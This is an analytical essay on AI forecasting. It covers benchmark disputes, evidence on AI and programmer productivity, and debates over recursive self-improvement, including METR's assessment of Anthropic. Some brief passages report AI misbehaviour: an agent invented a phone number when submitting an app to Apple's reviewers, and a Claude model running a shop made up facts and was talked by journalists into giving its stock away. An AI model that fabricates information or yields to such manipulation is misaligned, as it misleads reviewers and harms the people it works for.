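Alexander describes a cycle in which sceptics point out mistakes and larger models fix them, which implies that sceptics keep changing the test. Marcus has changed his examples, from trophies and fruit juice to thousand-move puzzles. His diagnosis has stayed much the same, but he now accepts more things as confirming it. In July 2025 he wrote that o3 and Grok 4, which run ordinary programs as part of their work, had accidentally vindicated his case for combining neural networks with symbols. His point about how the systems work is fair, but it is harder to reconcile with his earlier doubts about what companies building on language models could achieve.

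Pinker was better protected against later results, because he wrote in 2022 that even if a later GPT avoided all the blunders, this would show neither that human language works like a GPT nor that AGI was near. Nobody can accuse him of changing the test afterwards, but a view that no result could count against is not much use for forecasting.

The optimists have also changed their position. Alexander's 2022 post was titled "My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs", but size was only part of the solution. Reinforcement learning, tools and better harnesses also contributed a lot, and if every such addition counts as scaling, no success could show that scaling was insufficient. Patel, however, told Chollet in 2024 that even his most enthusiastic friends expected to need something besides scale. They thought it would be the easy part, and they were right about the ARC puzzles.

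OpenAI also asked for different rules. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the company ran the test with its own settings and announced a better result. ARC Prize defended its standard conditions as the only fair comparison, but now publishes both kinds of score. OpenAI's objection was reasonable, because human players could remember their plans between moves.

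Chollet has used the same criterion for AGI since at least 2024, although he can seem to change his standard more than anyone else because he releases a new version of his test each time models pass the old one. He said in 2024 that AGI will have arrived once nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. All three versions of the test consisted of such tasks when they were released. The fourth may not, because ARC Prize wants it to test the invention of genuinely new ideas, which most people would also find difficult. Faisal reports this aim and a planned release in early 2027.

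## Do high test scores lead to useful work and economic change?

ARC Prize has shown that a model can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people need, but employers do not pay people to play those games. A high score may not lead to economic change, because the model may be unreliable at real tasks, organisations may not adopt a reliable model, and adopting it may not raise their output.

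GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, but that did not mean it could do a lawyer's job. The health-software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests, but after hospitals adopted it, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Even wide adoption may not raise output much. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), but most used it so rarely that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor give these examples, and Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their account of each.

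### Reliability and the cost of checking

Small errors add up over a long job, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps. The chance rises to 90 per cent for an agent that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and to 99 per cent for one that is right 99.99 per cent of the time. On a benchmark of single steps, all three agents would score within one percentage point of each other.

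Real agents can often recover from mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of them does as well as one that gets 99.9 per cent of steps right. Recovery helps a great deal in programming, where running the code exposes many errors immediately. It helps less when a mistake is found only weeks later, as can happen when an agent orders the wrong part.

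An average score also doesn't show which tasks an agent fails. One agent might handle nine kinds of invoice perfectly and always get the tenth wrong, while another fails on a random tenth of all invoices. Both score 90 per cent. With the first agent, a manager can give the tenth kind to a person, but with the second, someone has to check every invoice. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues report in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that agents have improved much more slowly on measures of reliability than on average accuracy.

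Checking takes time too. If a person needs *h* minutes to do a task and *c* minutes to check the AI's attempt, and has to start again whenever the attempt is wrong, the average time with AI is

c + (1 − p) × h

where *p* is the chance that the attempt is right. For an hour's task that takes 15 minutes to check, an agent with a 90 per cent success rate brings the average down to 21 minutes. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average is 56 minutes, and with an 80 per cent success rate it is 62, so the person would be better off without the AI. Even a perfect agent cannot save the checking time until someone decides to stop checking.

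### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which transformed society, but slowly. They separate the invention of new methods, such as language models, from innovation, which turns those methods into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and diffusion follows as working practices, organisations and laws change to make good use of them. They think each stage has its own speed limit and expect large economic effects to take decades.

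In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two delays that the outside world imposes on AI. Developers have to wait for failures that a product can learn from, and people may not want to be guinea pigs in the meantime. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. But self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, because engineers had to make each version safe enough for the road before they could collect the data for the next one.

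Narayanan and Kapoor expect the use of AI to be most limited where mistakes do the most harm. They had earlier listed about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques, and they attribute much of the delay in adopting newer methods to safety concerns. They add that a lot of what a firm knows is in its employees' heads or is a trade secret, so a model cannot learn it by reading. They also argue that advances in medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people, which societies will not and should not allow developers to scale up quickly.

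Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI looks more useful than it is because benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that they don't measure the ability people think they measure. The bar exam tests how well candidates remember and apply legal knowledge, which suits language models, and leaves out skills that are hard to test on a computer. Narayanan noted in slides for the World Bank that a lawyer's job is not to answer bar exam questions all day. The two men think that across professions, the tasks that are easiest to measure are the least like real work. Kapoor and his later co-authors added that any task precise enough for a computer to mark is also precise enough for a developer to train on. But they accept that benchmarks can also understate ability, such as when an agent fails only because a website asks it to prove that it is human.

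Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reduced their thesis to the claim that a long causal chain lies between what AI can do and its effects on society. Many of the limits on the speed of those effects are outside the AI system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. They call this "a very weak claim", and it is hard to disagree with. But it is consistent with the effects taking three years or thirty. Their estimate of decades depends on the comparison with earlier technologies, and partly on choices they want people to make, such as keeping humans in charge of important decisions, which a government in a hurry could reject.

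### The reply from the AI Futures Project

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project argued that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious institutions, when the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool needs meetings, a contract, technicians and training, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can open ChatGPT. The paper cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. The project's members think AI spreads this way because it is general and somewhat like a human, so people can consult it as they would an assistant.

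They are right that the crime and sepsis tools of the 2010s are a poor guide to how language models spread. But their figures count everyone who uses AI at all, so they measure adoption rather than diffusion. A doctor who asks ChatGPT about a treatment plan may treat patients better, but probably does not treat many more of them. The largest gains would come from AI that treats patients without taking up a doctor's time, and the regulators and lawyers whom Narayanan and Kapoor describe still have influence over its use. The AI Futures Project reasonably objects that hours of use are a bad measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. But Amazon also had to spend years building warehouses.

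The project's second argument is that its forecast needs only a few early adopters: governments, armed forces and, above all, AI companies. The companies are good at using AI, and few rules stop them from doing so. This premise seems to have held up well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, although Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. If such acceleration kept building on itself, slow adoption in places such as hospitals would do little to hold it back.

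On limits to the speed of progress, the project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. It concludes that self-driving cars took decades because AI learns so little from each example, and sees no reason why future systems could not learn as efficiently as people, or more so. The point about learning is sound, although teenagers start with sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving.

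The argument leaves out the time it takes to prove that a system is safe. The United States has roughly one road death for every 80 million miles of driving. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death before a statistician could be 95 per cent confident that it was no more deadly than human drivers. Minor crashes provide earlier evidence, but a cleverer car would not make the test much shorter. The need for proof therefore limits how quickly AI can be adopted where failures are rare and terrible, but much less so where mistakes show up quickly and are easy to fix.

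Software is mostly in the second group. It also has enthusiastic users and few regulators, so if AI transforms any industry quickly, it should be software.

### Do programmers work faster with AI?

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three randomised trials in which companies tested early coding assistants. Among 4,867 developers, those given an assistant that suggested code as they typed completed 26 per cent more tasks. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of about 6 to 46 per cent.

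In METR's 2025 trial, by contrast, AI slowed programmers down (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The 16 participants had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects in the study. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, which mostly meant using the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers had forecast that AI would save them 24 per cent of the time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40 per cent.

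These programmers knew their projects extremely well and had to meet high standards, so checking and correcting the AI's code could easily have taken more time than it saved. Becker's team warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. The choice of tasks may also have been somewhat biased. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant admitted holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. The gap between the programmers' beliefs about their speed and their measured times is harder to explain away, and is a good reason to distrust anyone's impression of how much AI helps them.

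METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. This time AI reduced task duration by an estimated 18 per cent for the returning developers and 4 per cent for the new ones. Neither result is statistically significant, since the data are compatible with anything from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase for the returning developers, and from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase for the new ones.

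The bigger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without it. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The lower pay of $50 an hour, instead of $150, probably made this worse. METR concluded that AI probably saved more time than it had estimated, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much more.

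A tool's popularity doesn't prove that it speeds up work, since the programmers in the first trial also liked a tool that slowed them down. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, respondents' median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they remembered the first trial.

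By November METR had got round the refusals by giving everyone an AI model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot study in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that better models still help the people who use them. But the task had a single numerical score, which made it the kind of work that the models themselves do best.

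### From more code to more software

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, so the company reached its target, though only in the tenth month.

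He et al. compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They estimated that AI raised output about 1.5 times. The remaining increase reached all developers at once in early 2026, and nobody can tell from the data how much of it was due to AI. Developers gained only about 12 per cent when they first adopted AI, and more as they kept using it. The effect of adoption was 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed developers down on mature projects.

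The pull requests were also larger, and most of the evidence suggests that developers were not just splitting up their work to meet the target. But the company had more than three times as many pull requests to review and only one and a half times as many reviewers. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but would not show whether the code is slowly becoming harder to maintain. The researchers regard the gains as an upper bound for the industry, because this company was keen to use AI tools and did not limit spending on them.

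A pull request is still not a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows how many times higher each measure was after developers adopted successive AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents.

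| Measure | Multiple after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, notes that the figure for releases does not include an effect from autonomous agents, because they cannot release software directly. The drop from 17.3 to 1.3 is still very large, partly because lines of code are a bad measure of work. Demirer's team attributes the rest of the drop to weak links, the stages at which people still have to review, combine and publish what AI has written.

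The economists' estimates imply that more code is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made here to keep the example simple, the formula for finished software is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code and H is the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it. Both start at 1, and so does Y. Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and ten times as much code raises it by 26 per cent. After that, further code adds practically nothing, because output can never exceed its starting level by more than 26 per cent while H stays the same. But if H doubles along with X, output doubles too. The limit therefore lasts only as long as people do the reviewing and releasing, and optimists expect AI to take over those jobs as well.

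Demirer and his co-authors then looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in three of the four, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not increased. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data cannot show which explanation is right. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have helped more.

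*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) has data on that kind of work from 718 firms. When firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30 per cent more lines of code and submitted 23 per cent more pull requests. The number of tasks and projects the firms completed did not rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of the code needed revision. They found no significant effect on employment either, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in the firms' total staff. The data end in March 2026, so they offer little evidence about the models released since.

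### An agent publishes an app

All these studies measure people working with AI. Kapoor, Narayanan and 15 other researchers set up a project called CRUX to test what agents can do largely on their own, outside benchmarks. They give an agent a long, messy real-world task and read the records of what it did. In the first task, in 2026, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They kept the programming easy because they were more interested in whether the agent could sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through its review.

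The agent succeeded, and the app became available in Apple's store. The agent made two mistakes, one of which required a person to step in. It forgot where the right login details were, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and the agent spent most of the rest checking the app's status. The researchers warned Apple a month before publishing their findings because thousands of people might soon use agents to flood the store with apps.

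The researchers acknowledge that one success cannot establish a success rate, and they chose an app that was easy to write. But the result does show that an agent can do the form-filling between code and release, which Demirer's team treats as human work. It is not evidence that anyone wanted the app.

Other experiments of this kind have been less successful. Kapoor and colleagues describe a small office shop that Anthropic put under the control of a Claude model. The first version lost money because it planned poorly, made up facts and gave excessive discounts. A later version made a profit each week until journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded it to give everything away. Epoch AI has also tested six recent models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee,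 including the two that lead its index of AI ability. This strongly supports the complaint about construct validity, because Epoch ran both tests.

### Adoption and national productivity

In 2025 the AI Futures Project quoted a survey in which 62 per cent of programmers used AI for coding, and wrote of such figures that "All of these numbers are the lowest they will ever be." So far the prediction has held for programmers. In the survey's 2026 edition, cited by He and colleagues, over 70 per cent used AI every day.

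AI's effect on the economy is roughly the share of working hours in which people use it, multiplied by how much more they get done in those hours. The 2024 study that found use in 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of hours estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies that workers got a quarter more done in those hours. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimated that AI had raised American programmers' commits by 2.4 per cent by the end of 2024. If workers used AI for a fifth of their hours and got a quarter more done in them, productivity would rise by 5 per cent. Spread over five years, this would add one percentage point to annual growth, which is large by historical standards but far short of explosive growth.

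American productivity figures are good at the moment. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the first official estimate, which put growth in output per hour outside farming at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' revised release of 8 December, *Productivity and Costs* (2026), raised this to 4.9 per cent, the highest since 2020. A revision of that size within five weeks shows how noisy quarterly figures are. Over the whole year, productivity grew by 2.4 per cent.

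American labour productivity has grown by an average of 2.3 per cent a year since late 2019, well above the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2 per cent average since 1947. The current cycle began three years before ChatGPT, and the official figures do not separate AI from other causes. They are compatible with a modest contribution from AI, and rule out only the idea that it has already transformed the economy.

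### Results that each side expected

Narayanan and Kapoor's account predicts what the economists found in software, where large gains in writing code shrank at every later stage. The finding is especially useful to them because software has few of the safety rules they blame for delays elsewhere. But in 2025 they also wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering "appears to be modest". Within a year, developers at one company were producing at least 50% more pull requests because of AI. Their own CRUX experiment is also awkward for them, because the agent managed the sort of untidy work they had criticised benchmarks for leaving out.

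The AI Futures Project was right that people would adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, and that AI companies would be among the first to benefit. It also claimed that AI is "near-trivial" to fit into people's work. That is not generally true. A company with unlimited AI budgets still needed ten months and a new code review system to double its pull requests, and Chen and Stratton found a smaller rise in what firms completed than they probably would have if AI were that easy to fit in. These results are much weaker evidence against the project's main forecast, which depends on research inside a few AI companies and could hold even if app sales disappointed for years.

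The change in code review is the most interesting evidence for choosing between the two accounts. Once people had become the bottleneck, that company took months, not decades, to hand much of the reviewing to machines. If other firms do the same and the number of useful releases starts to catch up with the amount of code, an estimate of decades will look too long for software. If releases stay flat even though machines do most of the reviewing, the bottleneck must be elsewhere, perhaps in deciding what is worth building.

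## Can AI research by AI set off runaway progress?

The boldest forecasts depend on AI speeding up AI research. If AI systems can do that work, each new system can help build the next, a loop called recursive self-improvement. AI already writes much of the code at the companies that build it, so hardly anyone denies that some loop like this exists. Optimists and sceptics disagree about whether it is strong enough to cause runaway progress.

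### From I. J. Good to "AI 2027"

The mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, described the idea in 1965, in a passage quoted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

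AI research by AI would not necessarily set off runaway progress, because a machine might design a slightly better successor that found the next improvement much harder. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky treated the returns on cognitive reinvestment as the key issue. These returns are how much further a mind improves when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself again.

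In the scenario "AI 2027", a fictional company begins 2026 with AI making its research 50 per cent faster. By the autumn of 2027 it has hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, and makes roughly a year of progress every week. Research does not speed up in proportion to the added labour, because the company runs short of chips.

For runaway progress to occur, AI systems must first be able to do nearly all of AI research, including deciding what to try. Salvaggio, a critic of the AI industry, doubts that they are close. Automating this work must also make the whole process much faster, and Narayanan and Kapoor question whether more research means more progress. Then each improvement must bring the next one sooner, even though researchers have already found the easy ideas. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*,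 thinks the feedback loop is far too weak for that. Finally, the process must continue until AI is well beyond human experts. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, considers this possible but unlikely in the next three years.

### The part of the work that stays slow

Experiments limit the speed of automated research, just as they limited the sped-up Einstein. If AI does 90 per cent of a project 100 times as fast and the other 10 per cent takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about nine times as fast.

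Experiments are probably the slow part of AI research. To find out whether a new training method works, someone has to train a model with it, which takes chips and time. A method that helps a small model may also do nothing for a large one.

Even with this limit, a ninefold speed-up would fit nine years of progress into one. The slow part may also shrink, because a researcher with much more time to think between experiments might choose better ones, or learn the same thing from smaller ones. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading AI companies to estimate how easily research labour can replace computation. In one version of their model, labour could replace computation easily, but in another, which assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest models, it could hardly do so at all. Both versions used the same data, so the size of the bottleneck remains very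 uncertain.

### Returns to research

Even without any bottleneck, research would slow down if good ideas became scarce quickly enough. AI software doubles in efficiency when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good system. Let *r* be the number of such doublings each time the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling in efficiency doubles the amount of research it can do.

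If *r* is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research, but research also goes twice as fast, so it takes the same time as the last. The doublings speed up if *r* is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table uses an assumed time of six months for the first doubling. Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

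| Returns to research (*r*) | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 5,800 years | about 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 29 months | 12 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 2 months | 3 years |
| 3.6 | 2 days | 15 months |

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used low, middle and high estimates of 0.4, 1.2 and 3.6 for *r*. They concluded that an explosion driven by software alone would probably compress more than three years of progress into one, but was unlikely to compress more than ten. In 2024, Erdil and two colleagues had estimated *r* at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and more than 1 for some other kinds of software. The published estimates are therefore consistent with anything from a quick explosion to none, and Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate is only just above the threshold. Better estimates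 would require data on how much research each company had done and how much more efficient its software had become, most of which companies keep secret.

The shortage of chips also raises the value of *r* needed for progress to accelerate. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) assumes for simplicity that research labour and computation for experiments are about equally important. Doubling the labour then raises the effective amount of research by only 41 per cent (a factor of the square root of two), so *r* has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. An *r* of 1.2 is enough only if the estimate already accounts for the limit on chips, or if better software also reduces the computation that experiments need.

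### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most important evidence so far on the loop. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

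The main public measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought the pace of progress had probably doubled for well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

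METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The two central figures imply that other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. A company can apparently double its pace long before it can do without its researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

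Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the doubling matters more than it sounds. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training computation. If better methods had supplied half to two thirds of it, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up. If research output grows with the square root of labour, that would take 4 to 9 times as much labour. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she estimates about ten times as much, equivalent to giving each researcher ten days of working time for every day that passes.

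Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own figure. But her figure depends heavily on the square root. If labour mattered somewhat more than computation, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, she would need only 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The staff's impressions are also weak evidence for her figure. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions. For instance, programmers in its 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer, but acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

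### What Anthropic removed, and other objections

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did so to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders would need this information to estimate *r*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the report as finding no bottleneck or steep diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but readers cannot check the analysis behind that finding.

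Some suspect that the result suited Anthropic. invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in appearing to accelerate. However, Anthropic had been more cautious than METR, its evaluator. In August it said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document Anthropic considered it plausible that the speed-up was more than twofold, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the company's July models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. METR does not seem to have set out to find acceleration, either. Mowshowitz says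 that its team had not expected much, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The measure itself is easier to criticise. Like Epoch's index, it has no natural unit, so "twice as fast" is meaningful only if every point represents the same amount of progress. The models also score so high on many of Anthropic's tests that they have little room to improve there. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration did not occur.

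Mowshowitz concedes that public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The pace has probably increased, since most of METR's alternative analyses also suggest an increase, but estimates of its size and of AI's share in it depend largely on METR's judgment of evidence that nobody else outside Anthropic has seen.

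### Delegating, automating and speeding up

Some of the most striking figures about AI research measure delegation rather than automation, and delegation does not guarantee faster progress. Anthropic says that by August Claude was leading more than 26 per cent of its research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. This shows that people were handing over tasks, but it does not show how long they spent checking the results or whether the remaining tasks delayed everything else.

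*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a much stricter test. AI has fully automated research if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25 per cent. Anthropic would clearly fail this test, given what METR says about the most important parts of training. A company could also pass it without making faster progress, if AI replaced its researchers and worked at the same pace.

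In a 2025 passage quoted by the AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the number of AI papers was doubling in less than two years, but that it was unclear how much this added to progress. Researchers had crowded around popular ideas before, and had neglected neural networks for decades. New ideas are also less likely to catch on in fields with more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected automation to increase gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project replied that its own forecast contains no such moment either, and compared it to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. That is a good answer to the point about suddenness. The project concedes the point about the quality of ideas in part, saying that AI research, like any field, might become stuck on established ideas.

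Agents have so far done badly at directing their own research. Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 that, like the CRUX experiment with the iPhone app, gave agents an open-ended task and had people judge the result. The researchers took questions from unpublished papers that scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents had to design and run experiments to answer each question without seeing the paper, and the scientists graded their work. The agents could build the software they needed, but they made poor use of feedback and kept going when an approach had plainly failed. Salvaggio suspects that a closed loop of similar agents would keep amplifying the same ideas, like a microphone next to its own loudspeaker.

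This study is the best evidence that AI cannot yet do research alone. It is weaker evidence against claims about speed, because Anthropic's loop is not closed. Its researchers can choose the questions and tell an agent when to give up, and the experiments supply information that no model had before. The study also used models from before GPT-6 Astra, which was good at learning from failed attempts in unfamiliar games. Repeating the study with newer models would be more informative than another count of lines of code.

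In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) now says that his view of AI as a normal technology holds unless some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He takes that possibility seriously, but argues that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. Even if a laboratory were automated, AI would still have to spread through the economy, which is slow. The AI Futures Project answers that a superintelligence could help to remove the obstacles to that spread, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. That may be true, but it assumes that self-improvement has already come most of the way to superintelligence.

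### Naam's weak loop

Naam expects AI to improve extremely quickly compared with other technologies. He accepts that it is already helping to improve itself, but calculates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. As an illustration, if each improvement led to another a tenth to a fifth as large, and so on, the total would be only 11 to 25 per cent more than the first improvement.

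His reasons are that ideas get harder to find, that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that companies have needed exponentially more resources to keep up the pace. Better AI may therefore be necessary just to stop progress from slowing. He also wrote in September that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's assessment, published less than six weeks later, is strong evidence against that claim, at least for Anthropic.

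It is weaker evidence against his main calculation. Handing work to AI for the first time can give research a large boost even if *r* is well below 1, and the boost then fades as ideas run out. Cotra agrees with Naam that ideas get harder to find, and points out that AI must then contribute more and more just to keep the pace at twice the old rate. She thinks AI's contribution will keep growing and that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If Anthropic's pace falls back towards the old rate over the next year while its computation grows as usual, Naam's estimate will look about right. If the pace instead rises to three or four times the old rate, the loop must be much stronger than he thought. Naam has said that forecasters keep underestimating AI and that he could be the next to do so.

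### Patel's change of mind

Until recently, Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel still holds that models fail to learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot be his video editor. However, he has changed his mind about how much this matters. He argues that if AI becomes good at the narrow job of AI research, it can find the missing abilities itself, and a single year might bring as much progress as came between GPT-3 and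 GPT-6.

Patel relies mainly on a comparison with mathematics. AI has been better at proofs and counterexamples than at new theories, and the philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions. Patel replies that AI still solved a Millennium Prize problem. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, whereas AI companies mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model. Persistence and a wide knowledge of other people's ideas may be enough for that. Patel gives the transformer as an example. Researchers had identified its central mechanism, attention, before the transformer appeared in 2017, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier.

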